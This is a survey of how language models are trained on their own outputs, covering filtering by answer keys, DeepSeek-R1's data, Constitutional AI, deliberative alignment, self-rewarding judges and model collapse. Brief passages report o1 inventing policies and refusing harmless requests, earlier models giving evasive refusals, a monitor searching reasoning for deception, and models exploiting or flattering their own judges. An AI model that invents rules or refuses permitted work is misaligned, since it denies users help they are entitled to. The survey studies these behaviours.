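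After one round with the smallest model, this raised MedQA accuracy to 44.5%, compared with 41.6% for ReST-EM. Using the correct answer to guide the model's reasoning, much as STaR's hints do, also gave 41.6%. The full method, which adds a second filter to remove repetitive reasoning, reached 45.3%. Over three rounds, three model sizes and both datasets, it averaged 71.3%, compared with 69.7% for ReST-EM and 62.5% before self-training. Its answers were also about 42% shorter than at the start. A version that also learned from wrong answers, using direct preference optimization, averaged 73.4%.

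This is a modest gain over ReST-EM, and the method has two weaknesses. It can't help with questions where no attempt mentions the right answer. And on a multiple-choice exam, a model that switches between options will sometimes reach the right one by chance, so cutting the attempt off there may preserve a lucky guess.

The same experiments also compared self-training with training on solutions from a stronger teacher, DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K, which the models could mostly solve already, self-training averaged 85.0% and training on the teacher's solutions averaged 81.2%. On MedQA, the teacher's solutions did better, averaging 59.8% against 57.6% for self-training, and their lead was more than five points for the largest model. A teacher's solutions seem to help most on questions that a model can't yet solve.

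### People still write the problems and the answer keys

ReST-EM needed no human-written solutions apart from a handful of worked examples in the prompt, and on the problems the model could solve, its own solutions were better training data than human-written ones. It still needed MATH's problems and answers and APPS's problems and test cases. Singh and colleagues list this as a limitation, since any new task requires a way to score answers and a new set of problems, which would have to come from people. The set can be fairly small, as 1,000 MATH problems were enough for a significant gain.

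Writing good problems is also harder than solving them. Yuan and colleagues point out that a well-educated student can solve hundreds of math word problems in a day but would struggle to invent varied and instructive ones. When they had a model write new questions, accuracy improved little or not at all. A program can generate both problems and answers for addition or for Chaudhry's integer puzzles, but only because a short calculation can produce each answer. For medical questions or competition mathematics, someone has to write the question and work out the correct answer before a model can check its own solutions.

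## DeepSeek-R1: a fine-tuning set of 800,000 mostly self-generated examples

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used answer-key filtering on a much larger scale to build DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. One stage of training used 804,745 fine-tuning examples, and the appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains where they came from. Models wrote nearly all of the text. People rewrote some early examples to set the style and checked others. Contest organizers, teachers and programmers had already written most of the problems that made automatic filtering possible.

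### R1-Zero learns to reason without worked solutions

The pipeline began with an experimental model called R1-Zero. The team trained it by applying reinforcement learning with GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model with no post-training. The model wrote 16 answers to each question and was rewarded for correct final answers and for using the required format. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

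The team skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human solutions would limit the model. People who write up a solution usually leave out their false starts and checking. R1-Zero produced much more of both as training went on, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

These habits may have come partly from R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add those answers on purpose, but acknowledges that the base model may have learned from them.

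### People set the style of the reasoning

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To fix this, the team built a small starter set, with a few thousand problems as its base:

1. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each problem.
2. Programs discarded solutions with a wrong final answer, and also those that repeated themselves or mixed languages.
3. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style.
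4. A language model received these rewrites as examples and rewrote more of the reasoning in the same way. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, also cleaned up the formatting, translated stray passages into the language of the question, and wrote a short solution to follow the reasoning.
5. Annotators checked the model's rewrites.

The team calls its motive "primarily product-driven". Users find reasoning more engaging when it reads like a person's thoughts, so R1 often writes "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided the first person. The team concedes that this may lead users to trust the model too much. R1-Zero produced the solutions, and the annotators mostly changed how the reasoning sounded.

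A fresh copy of DeepSeek-V3-Base, fine-tuned on the starter set, followed instructions much better than R1-Zero, scoring 71.7 on a standard test where R1-Zero scored 46.6. It was worse at mathematics, scoring 59.0% on AIME, which the team attributes to the small size of the starter set. Another stage of reinforcement learning, with an added reward for staying in one language, raised AIME accuracy to 74.0%.

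### The improved model writes most of the set

This model then generated most of the fine-tuning data. The team gave it many reasoning problems, sampled several answers to each, and kept only the correct ones, as STaR had done on a small scale. The team also removed answers whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. It does not report how many answers it sampled per problem or what share it kept.

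The team checked many of the answers with rules and test cases, but these methods fail when a correct answer can take many forms. If the reference answer to a chemistry question is "the reaction slows down" and the model writes "the rate falls", a program that compares the two strings would reject a correct answer. For such problems, the team used DeepSeek-V3 as a judge. It received the question, the reference answer and the candidate, wrote an analysis, and labeled the candidate correct or incorrect. Its instructions required a correct candidate to agree with the reference in both reasoning and conclusion.

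A judge with a reference answer doesn't have to solve the problem itself, which is where judges without one often go wrong. The team found this method robust when the answer was a phrase or a single sentence, but of limited use for long or open-ended answers. They give no error rate for DeepSeek-V3 as a judge.

A judge as unreliable as the language model in Gupta and Joshi's MATH-500 example would have done limited harm to the data here, because the model writing the answers was already good. If 74% of its answers are correct, as on AIME, 88% of those kept by a filter with that judge's error rates would be correct.

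The finished set had the following composition. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Subject | Examples | Average tokens per example | Share of examples | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49% | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26% | 36% |
| Science and technology (STEM) | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% | 1% |
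| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22% | 6% |

General prompts make up more than 20% of the examples but only about 6% of the text, because their answers are short. Mathematics and code, where automatic checks work best, make up more than 90% of the text.

### People check the general examples

One of the general prompts in the appendix asks for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along", which can't be graded against an answer key. For writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks, the team reused parts of the fine-tuning set it had made for DeepSeek-V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the answers to such prompts, and human annotators verified them.

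R1 was supposed to reason before answering, so the team also had DeepSeek-V3 write reasoning for some of these prompts, though not for simple ones such as "hello". The team asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone, and some thought at the start about who the user was and what they needed. Human annotators then checked the outputs for accuracy, as answer keys and test cases did for mathematics and code. The model being trained wrote little or none of the text in this part of the set.

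The self-generated part is therefore roughly three quarters of the set. The team puts it at about 600,000 examples, although the mathematics, code, science and logic examples in the table add up to 626,933. The totals probably differ because the team handled program repair and web design with the general data but counted them as code.

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 each supplied training data for the other, so "self-generated" also needs qualifying. DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning set had 1.5 million examples. For its mathematics, code and logic problems, the team began with solutions from an internal version of R1, which were accurate but too long and badly formatted. The team trained a separate expert model for each subject on both ordinary answers and R1's, then used reinforcement learning to blend the two styles. It then used rejection sampling to select accurate, concise answers from the experts for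 DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning set.

In a test, training the older DeepSeek-V2.5 on the experts' data raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.6% to 83.2% and lengthened its average answer from 769 tokens to 1,510. DeepSeek-V3, trained partly on this data, later rewrote R1's reasoning, judged its answers and provided its general training examples.

### Human work outside the example count

The count of 804,745 examples doesn't reflect the work of the people who wrote the problems. For reinforcement learning, the team used 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 real software bugs, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Programs generated some of the logic problems, but people had written most of the other problems for unrelated purposes, such as running a contest or reporting a software bug. The team excluded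 mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, so the available checks also limited what the model practiced.

The team collected 5,151 programming problems from the contest website Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. Because the sites do not publish their original test cases, DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote programs that generated new ones, including inputs large enough to make inefficient solutions run out of time. Some of these tests were bound to be faulty, so the team checked them against thousands of contestants' past submissions, already marked right or wrong. It threw out any test that a correct submission failed, and from the remainder selected tests that caught incorrect submissions.

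Human preferences played a much smaller part than in Meta's Llama models. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers ranked by DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled. The team averaged the verdicts, dropped pairs without a clear winner, and made sure the preferred answers were not simply longer. The prompts came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their conversations. For safety, the team used 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe under written guidelines, but it does not specify whether people or a model applied the labels.

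The team used these reward models only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning. When training against the helpfulness model went on longer, its scores kept rising, but the trained model got worse at programming contests. The team writes that where it had no reliable reward, it used human annotation to create fine-tuning data and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

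The amount of human work is hard to measure. The author list credits two researchers with leading data labeling for the whole project, but the team does not report how many annotators it employed or what they cost. Creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 hours of processor time, which the team values at $10,000 based on an assumed rental price. That is a little over one cent per example, excluding the annotators' pay and the cost of training the model that wrote the answers.

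### What training on the set achieved

The team fine-tuned another fresh copy of DeepSeek-V3-Base on the full set. The resulting model scored 78.1% on AIME, compared with 74.0% for the model that had written the mathematics answers. On Aider-Polyglot, which tests code editing in several programming languages, the score rose from 25.6% to 44.8%. The team credits much of the coding gain to the added software-engineering examples, which did not come from rejection sampling. Scores on several other tests barely changed. The final stage of reinforcement learning mainly improved general conversation and instruction following, and raised the AIME score to 79.8%.

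The AIME scores could partly reflect memorized problems. The team took its mathematics training problems only from competitions before 2023 and removed text that overlapped with the tests, but it admits that reworded versions of test problems could have remained. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's training, the model still solved 75%.

The same examples worked well for much smaller models from other companies. The team fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and did no reinforcement learning afterward. For one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, it also ran the opposite experiment, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and none of R1's examples:

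| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Most of these examples were self-training data for R1, but training the Qwen and Llama models on them was distillation from a far larger model. The comparison suggests that the 32-billion-parameter model could learn methods from R1's answers that it did not discover through its own trial and error. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, three times the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but remained well behind GPT-4o on science and programming.

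These results don't show how much the filter contributed, because the team did not train a version on unfiltered answers. The team also did not train the small models on human-written solutions to the same problems, so its experiments don't fully support its statement that distilled models "consistently outperform" those trained on human data.

### A direct test of the filter in 2026

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) includes the missing comparison, for long programming tasks. The researchers chose nine open-source projects by hand and looked for linked pull requests (proposed code changes that other programmers review), such as one that adds a feature and a later one that repairs it. A language model turned each change into a task description without revealing the solution. GLM-4.6, an open model, then attempted up to five linked tasks in a row, building on its own earlier code.

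GLM-4.6 also judged the attempts, comparing each with the human programmers' code and scoring it from 0 to 1. Attempts that scored below 0.8 went back with comments for up to three revisions, and the team discarded any that still fell short. Like DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.6 judged against a reference, but it read the code without running it.

The team then fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on 1,181 of its own attempts with the filter and on 1,181 without it:

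| Benchmark | GLM-4.6 before training | Unfiltered attempts | Filtered attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 0.608 | 0.090 | 0.618 |
| Using many tools (Toolathlon) | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
| Data science code (DS-1000) | 0.522 | 0.322 | 0.544 |
| Customer service (τ²-bench retail) | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.169 |
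| Average | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.421 |

Training on unfiltered attempts halved the model's average score and nearly eliminated its ability to repair software. The effect is far larger than in *Terminal-Universe*, where filtering added about two points at most. The team attributes the drop to noise in the unfiltered attempts. The team's task design may have made this worse, since a mistake in one task carries over into the next and a failed attempt can become a long demonstration of errors.

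The filter was much better at preventing harm than at improving the model. Filtered training raised GLM-4.6's average by only 0.016, all of it from scientific programming. Across the other four benchmarks, the model did slightly worse than before training.

The choice of tasks also mattered. Training on the project's main set of 239 examples, all from linked changes, brought the average on these five benchmarks to 0.450. Training on 2,786 examples from isolated changes lowered the software-repair score to 0.166. The team paid nobody to write solutions, but human programmers had produced both the sequences of tasks and the reference code over years of work.

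### Filtering between two stages of reinforcement learning

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a recipe close to R1's, which Tencent used for a model that interprets images for robots. The developers first fine-tuned the model on a broad mixture of tasks, most of which had answers without any reasoning. They added a few tens of thousands of reasoning examples that people and models had produced together, and verified each one. Reinforcement learning then improved the model's reasoning.

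At that point the model wrote four candidates for each of a large number of prompts that had previously had only a bare answer. Three filters followed:

- The final answer had to score above a threshold on the same measure that reinforcement learning had used. Many robot tasks have no simple right or wrong answer. If the model must point to a cup's handle, for example, its score falls steadily with distance from the correct point, so the developers had to decide how close was close enough.
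- A language model graded the reasoning and rejected candidates that were incoherent, repetitive or poorly grounded in the image. This targets lucky guesses.
- The developers favored prompts on which the candidates agreed with one another. Agreement makes a lucky guess less likely, but it probably also tilts the data toward easy prompts.

About a million examples remained. The developers used them to train a fresh copy of the pretrained model rather than the model that had generated them, whose outputs had become less varied by the end of reinforcement learning. They ran this cycle once. In the second stage of reinforcement learning, they trained one copy on tasks with graded scores and another on tasks with right-or-wrong answers, then merged the two.

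The finished model averaged 65.6 on 38 benchmarks, compared with 61.2 for the strongest rival of similar size. The whole recipe, including new data and a new architecture, contributed to that result, so it is weak evidence of what the filters alone achieved. The recipe also relied on human annotation where no automatic measure existed. For videos of social situations, people labeled gaze, pointing, posture and displayed emotion.

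*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) follows the recent pattern of training specialist models and distilling them into one. DeepSeek used on-policy distillation in place of the mixed reinforcement learning stage in its previous model's training. In this method, the student model writes its own answers, and a specialist teacher model computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The student learns from all of its answers, including the bad ones, so this step needs no filter. The specialists still learn from rewards, which require either a reliable automatic check or a judgment of quality.

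## Models as judges of their own answers: written principles and self-assigned scores

Open-ended tasks, such as responding to a request for help with shoplifting or choosing the better of two cover letters, have no answer key. For these tasks, Meta relied on human comparisons, and DeepSeek had people check the answers. Other developers have had a model judge the answers, using either written principles or a general quality scale.

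### Constitutional AI: the model criticizes, revises and compares

Anthropic's early assistants often answered sensitive questions with stock replies such as "I can't answer that", because the crowdworkers who compared their answers had rewarded evasive ones. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train a model that would decline harmful requests and explain why. They replaced the human labels for harmlessness with judgments a model made using 16 written principles.

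The first stage produces fine-tuning data:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke harm. Asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. The model receives a principle picked at random and criticizes its answer. In this case it notes that the hacking would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal.
3. It rewrites the answer, now advising against the idea.
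4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with newly drawn principles, for four revisions in all.
5. The developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

In this stage, the model revises each answer, and every revision goes into the training set without filtering. This suits cases where most first answers are bad, because a filter would keep few of them.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In one series about stealing from a grocery store, the model wrote in its second critique that the revised answer was perfect, but in its fourth that frank talk of illegality might be too intense for young children. The first revision usually removed most of the harm anyway. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well.

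In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model chooses the less harmful one using a randomly drawn principle. One principle asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The training label is the judge's probability for each answer, so close choices affect training less than clear ones. When the judge reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100% for every choice. The team limited them to between 40% and 60%, because the trained model otherwise learned to give extreme answers. The team then trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and used it to guide reinforcement learning.

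People still supplied a lot of the data. The reward model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts. Crowdworkers also compared the finished models more than 18,000 times and judged the new model significantly less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels. The new model was almost never evasive.

The test favored the new model, though, because Bai and colleagues told these evaluators to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one. The workers whose labels trained the older model had received no such instruction. Part of the improvement may therefore come from clearer instructions, which human annotators could also have followed.

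After too much reinforcement learning, the model became harsh toward users and added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. The team rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, which seemed to help. With human labels, the same correction would have required new comparisons.

### Deliberative alignment: the rules disappear before training

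Constitutional AI uses its principles to produce training data but doesn't teach the model their text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that does, which the company used for its o-series reasoning models. It comes closer to rejection sampling:

1. The developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They give it prompts sorted by safety category, together with OpenAI's rules for that category. The model reasons about which rules apply, then answers.
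3. A judge model that also sees the rules scores the results, and the developers discard the poor ones.
4. They delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains: the bare prompt, the reasoning and the answer.
5. Reinforcement learning follows, with the same judge providing rewards.

Deleting the rules forces the model to learn them, because it must reproduce reasoning about rules it can no longer see. In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for payment methods that the police can't trace and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The o1 model decodes it, recalls the policy against facilitating wrongdoing, and refuses.

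Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* compares this kind of self-training to the occultist Aleister Crowley's attempt to give up the word "I" by cutting himself with a razor whenever he said it. Crowley could train himself this way because he could always tell when he had said the word. A model like o1 can likewise understand a rule before it reliably follows it.

The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 gave safe answers to 92% of a difficult set of harmful requests, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o, an earlier model that answers without reasoning first. Models that refuse more harmful requests often refuse more innocent ones too, but o1 also answered slightly more of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" (94%, compared with 92.4% for GPT-4o).

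These figures compare two models that differ in much more than their safety training, and a model graded the answers. In the paper on the method, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) report experiments that separate the stages, and they found that fine-tuning gave the model a strong starting point and reinforcement learning then refined its reasoning about safety.

A model that has learned to recall rules may also invent them. OpenAI used a GPT-4o monitor to search o1's reasoning for deception on about 100,000 synthetic prompts. The monitor flagged 180 answers, and in 91 of these o1 had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In one case, o1 refused to write a study plan for a university application because it had decided that this would be cheating.

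In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the method good at preventing ordinary misuse but unsafe as a main strategy. The model judges its own outputs during training, which can amplify a flaw in the starting model, and people check the results only afterward. He also points out that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were designed for models without this training.

There is little outside evidence on deliberative alignment. *STAIR* (2025), which proposes a rival method, tried to reproduce it with open reasoning models, using 25,000 safety prompts and rules drafted by OpenAI's o1-preview. It selected successful refusals and fine-tuned on them. The result resisted jailbreaks less well than a model trained with STAIR's own method, but the paper describes only the fine-tuning stage, so the comparison is not a fair test of OpenAI's full procedure. OpenAI has continued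 to use deliberative alignment. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) lists gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, among the models trained this way.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models: scoring general answers

Safety rules cover only part of what an assistant does. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model score its own answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.

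The team first trained the model on 3,200 human-written prompts and answers to teach it to respond to requests, and on another 1,630 examples to teach it to judge answers. To make the judging examples, the team had an early version of the model evaluate answers that people had already ranked, then used a form of rejection sampling, keeping only the evaluations that agreed with the human rankings.

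Each round of self-training then went as follows:

1. Llama 2-Chat, Meta's finished chat model, wrote new prompts in the style of the human ones.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. It scored every answer three times, and the team averaged the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair, unless their scores were equal.
5. The team trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization.

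Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is the model trained only on the starting examples. The other two used 3,964 and 6,942 self-scored pairs:

| Measure | Iteration 1 (starting examples only) | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average length of answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
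| Math, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

GPT-4 judged which answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's. The model's answers more than doubled in length, which may explain some of the gain, since longer answers tend to get higher ratings. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written each answer, and they too preferred the later versions. Math and reasoning improved little, and accuracy on factual questions fell. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes earlier self-rewarding methods as weak in mathematics.

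The model became a slightly better judge over the two self-scored rounds, but training on judging examples drawn from human rankings had helped much more. Before that training, it agreed with people 65.1% of the time. The examples added 13.6 percentage points, and the two rounds added another 3. When the team left out the examples, the model's scores drifted toward 4 out of 5, and the team could collect only 541 usable pairs in the first self-scored round.

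The wording of the scale mattered even more. A different five-point scale, which described each score as a category instead of adding up points, lowered agreement from 65.1% to 26.6%.

A judge that stops improving can hold back self-training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the judge's feedback becomes less useful and the model learns to exploit the judge's errors. A later method, Meta-Rewarding, therefore has the model evaluate its own judgments and trains it on those evaluations too.

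### Why training on the top answers failed

Yuan and colleagues also tried ordinary rejection sampling. They added 11,254 answers with a perfect score to the starting examples and fine-tuned on the mixture. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with a model trained only on the 3,200 human-written examples and lost 30%. The team found no settings under which this approach helped. A model trained on 3,964 pairs instead won 49.2% of comparisons with the same baseline and lost 14.5%.

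One likely reason is that a perfect score was a weak sign of quality. On a test set of ranked human answers, only 41.5% of the answers that the model scored 5 out of 5 were people's first choice. Prompts had 2.85 answers on average, so picking at random would have found a first choice about 35% of the time, barely less often than the filter did. The best and worst of four answers usually differ more clearly in quality, and training on the pair also shows the model what to avoid.

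Llama 2's developers made rejection sampling work for general requests, but they trained their reward models on more than a million human comparisons. When the filter is weak, developers seem to gain more from using it to compare answers than from keeping the answers it scores highest.

### The gap between judging and generating

Self-judging can improve a model only if the answers it selects are better than its average answer. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation-verification gap:

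gap = J(selected answers) − J(all answers),

where J is average quality. It measures how much a model would gain by learning to imitate the selected answers perfectly.

For right-or-wrong answers, the gap is the accuracy of the kept data minus p, the chance that a single candidate is correct. A judge that accepts good and bad answers at the same rate has a gap of zero. One that accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones has a gap of 40 percentage points at p = 0.5 but only about 4 at p = 0.95, because there are few errors left to remove. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room left for improvement.

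They measured the gap in Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had received no post-training. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and graded every one. On math problems, small models gained little or nothing with most grading methods. With a stable grading method, the relative gap grew steadily with the compute used in pretraining.

Models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers to factual questions. Qwen-2 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters all gained less than one point on a set of 3,610 such questions, even though the largest answered 41% correctly. If a model hasn't learned when a treaty was signed, it has nothing to check its answer against. This may also be why self-scoring didn't help the Llama 2 model with facts.

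Most models gained nothing from grading their own solutions to simple four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, even though checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. Self-grading helps only if the model can carry out the check. Only the largest models benefited, but their gains were large. For example, filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%.

The gap also fell almost to zero within two or three rounds when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models had approved. The rate was similar for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models became more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts, so they were losing correct answers they had given only rarely. Some of the first round's improvement came from the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learning to put their answers in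 the required format, not from judging their own answers.

Combining several ways of judging helps somewhat. For Qwen-2 72B, three grading methods used separately gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, while keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points. The three methods' errors overlapped only partly, even though the same model made all the judgments.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) finds the same limits in research on models that criticize their own work. Self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer, especially in small models, and a critic can't point out a fact it hasn't learned.

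### Sharpening: more of what the model already prefers

A model's judgments come from the same parameters as its answers, so they can't contain knowledge the model lacks. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue that self-judging instead "sharpens" the model, making it more likely to give answers it already rates highly.

The simplest version uses the model's own probability as the score. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes this case, with the score of an answer y equal to log π(y), where π(y) is the probability that the model writes it. Suppose that training multiplies each probability by e^(score/β), as in a common form of reinforcement learning, and rescales the results to add up to one. A smaller β means a stronger push toward high scores. The new probability is then proportional to

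π(y) × e^(log π(y)/β) = π(y)^(1 + 1/β).

With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities before rescaling. For a question with three possible answers, this gives:

| Answer | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 66% | 87% |
| B | 30% | 24% | 11% |
| C | 20% | 11% | 2% |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 87% without outside help if A is correct, but falls from 30% to 11% if B is correct. Treating a majority vote among the model's answers as correct carries the same risk.

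Sharpening can still make a model that is right half the time on many questions far more reliable on a single attempt. Huang and colleagues proved that fine-tuning on selected answers is close to the best possible way to sharpen a model, provided the model already produces good answers often enough. Yuan and colleagues similarly interpret their own results as showing that self-rewarding mainly helped the model make better use of existing knowledge.

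This limit applies only when the judge has no information beyond what is in the model. In Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment, people wrote principles and the model applied them, so the training data included human decisions about what counts as a good answer. Deliberative alignment also teaches the model to answer as if the principles were still in its prompt. Running a program or consulting a reference answer brings in outside information too. Self-Rewarding Language Models used less outside information, mainly the five criteria and the human rankings behind the judging examples.

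### Do models favor their own writing?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had language models compare summaries of news articles. Models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own summaries from other writers' more often than chance. They tended to score their own higher, even where people saw no difference in quality. Fine-tuning a model to recognize its own writing strengthened this preference, which suggests that recognition is part of the cause.

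A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on math, factual and coding questions with known answers. Much of the self-preference of capable models was justified. But when a model's own answer was wrong, the model often still preferred it to a correct one. This bias was more pronounced in stronger models, although they were wrong less often. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced the bias.

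A judge model's preference for its own answers over another model's matters less in self-training, where all the candidates usually come from the same model. The greater risk is that the judge approves errors it would make itself. Song and colleagues found that their models most often gave their own answers 10 out of 10. They call this self-bias, though a judge that gives high scores to all answers would produce the same pattern.

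Judges may also be biased toward familiar wording. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that LLM judges rated text higher than people did when the text was predictable to the judge, whether or not the judge had written it. A filter with this bias would select a model's most typical answers, much as sharpening does.

### People write the principles and check the judges

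In Constitutional AI, 16 short principles replaced the tens of thousands of human harmlessness labels that such training normally requires. The model used each principle to judge about 11,000 comparisons on average, so a badly worded one could do far more damage than a careless annotator. Bai and colleagues chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and they recommended that a larger group of stakeholders develop future versions.

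Some later documents explain their reasoning at length. In an experiment published in 2026, researchers at Anthropic wrote guidance on how a model should regard its own replacement. The guidance discusses how fear of termination can distort judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The researchers compared several ways of teaching it to a model, including fine-tuning on conversations that followed the guidance, with written reasoning modeled on OpenAI's deliberative alignment.

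OpenAI no longer needs people to write or label answers in this part of its training, but people still write the policies, which the company expects to keep revising. Guan and colleagues argue that fewer people will be qualified to label answers as models improve, and they want to reserve human expertise for evaluation.

Evaluation includes checking the judge before relying on it. Anthropic's researchers wrote 438 pairs of answers to test model judges, and made about half of them deliberately difficult. Large models that reasoned step by step came close to the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Yuan and colleagues needed human rankings to discover that one of their two scoring scales was useless. According to Lambert's *Lecture 7*, models can score answers cheaply in post-training generally, but benchmarks and correct labels still require people.

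Annotators who write prompts and compare answers also observe how a model behaves, and developers lose some of these observations when a model takes over the judging. Bai and colleagues warn that their method makes it easier to release systems that people have not thoroughly tested or observed.

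## Repeated self-training without an outside check: model collapse and majority votes

The judges in Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment applied principles that people had written. Other researchers removed that outside help too, either by training models for many rounds on everything the models wrote or by using the models' own votes to decide which answers were right.

### Model collapse

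In the *Nature* paper *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested training with no filter. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta language model, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation of each 64-token passage in the articles, which produced an artificial dataset the size of the original. The next model trained on that dataset and wrote another, and so on. Over the generations, the models' perplexity on real articles, a measure of prediction error, rose from about 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails.

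Rare material disappears first. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions an unusual fact, and the model writes a thousand texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it, in which case the next model has no example to learn from. Common facts almost never vanish this way, so the output becomes less varied with each generation. The models also fit their data imperfectly, and each one passes its errors on to the next.

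In this experiment, artificial text replaced all the human text. When Shumailov and colleagues instead kept a random tenth of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept all the original data and added each round's output to it. They tested small language models trained on children's stories and models that generate molecules and images. Errors kept growing when new data replaced old data, but not when the data accumulated.

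They also proved this for linear regression. When each round's data replace the previous round's, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. When the data accumulate, round n's data make up only 1/n of the total, and their contribution to the squared error shrinks as 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below 1.65 times that of the first round, however many rounds are run. Accumulation limits the error, but it doesn't make the model any better than the original data would.

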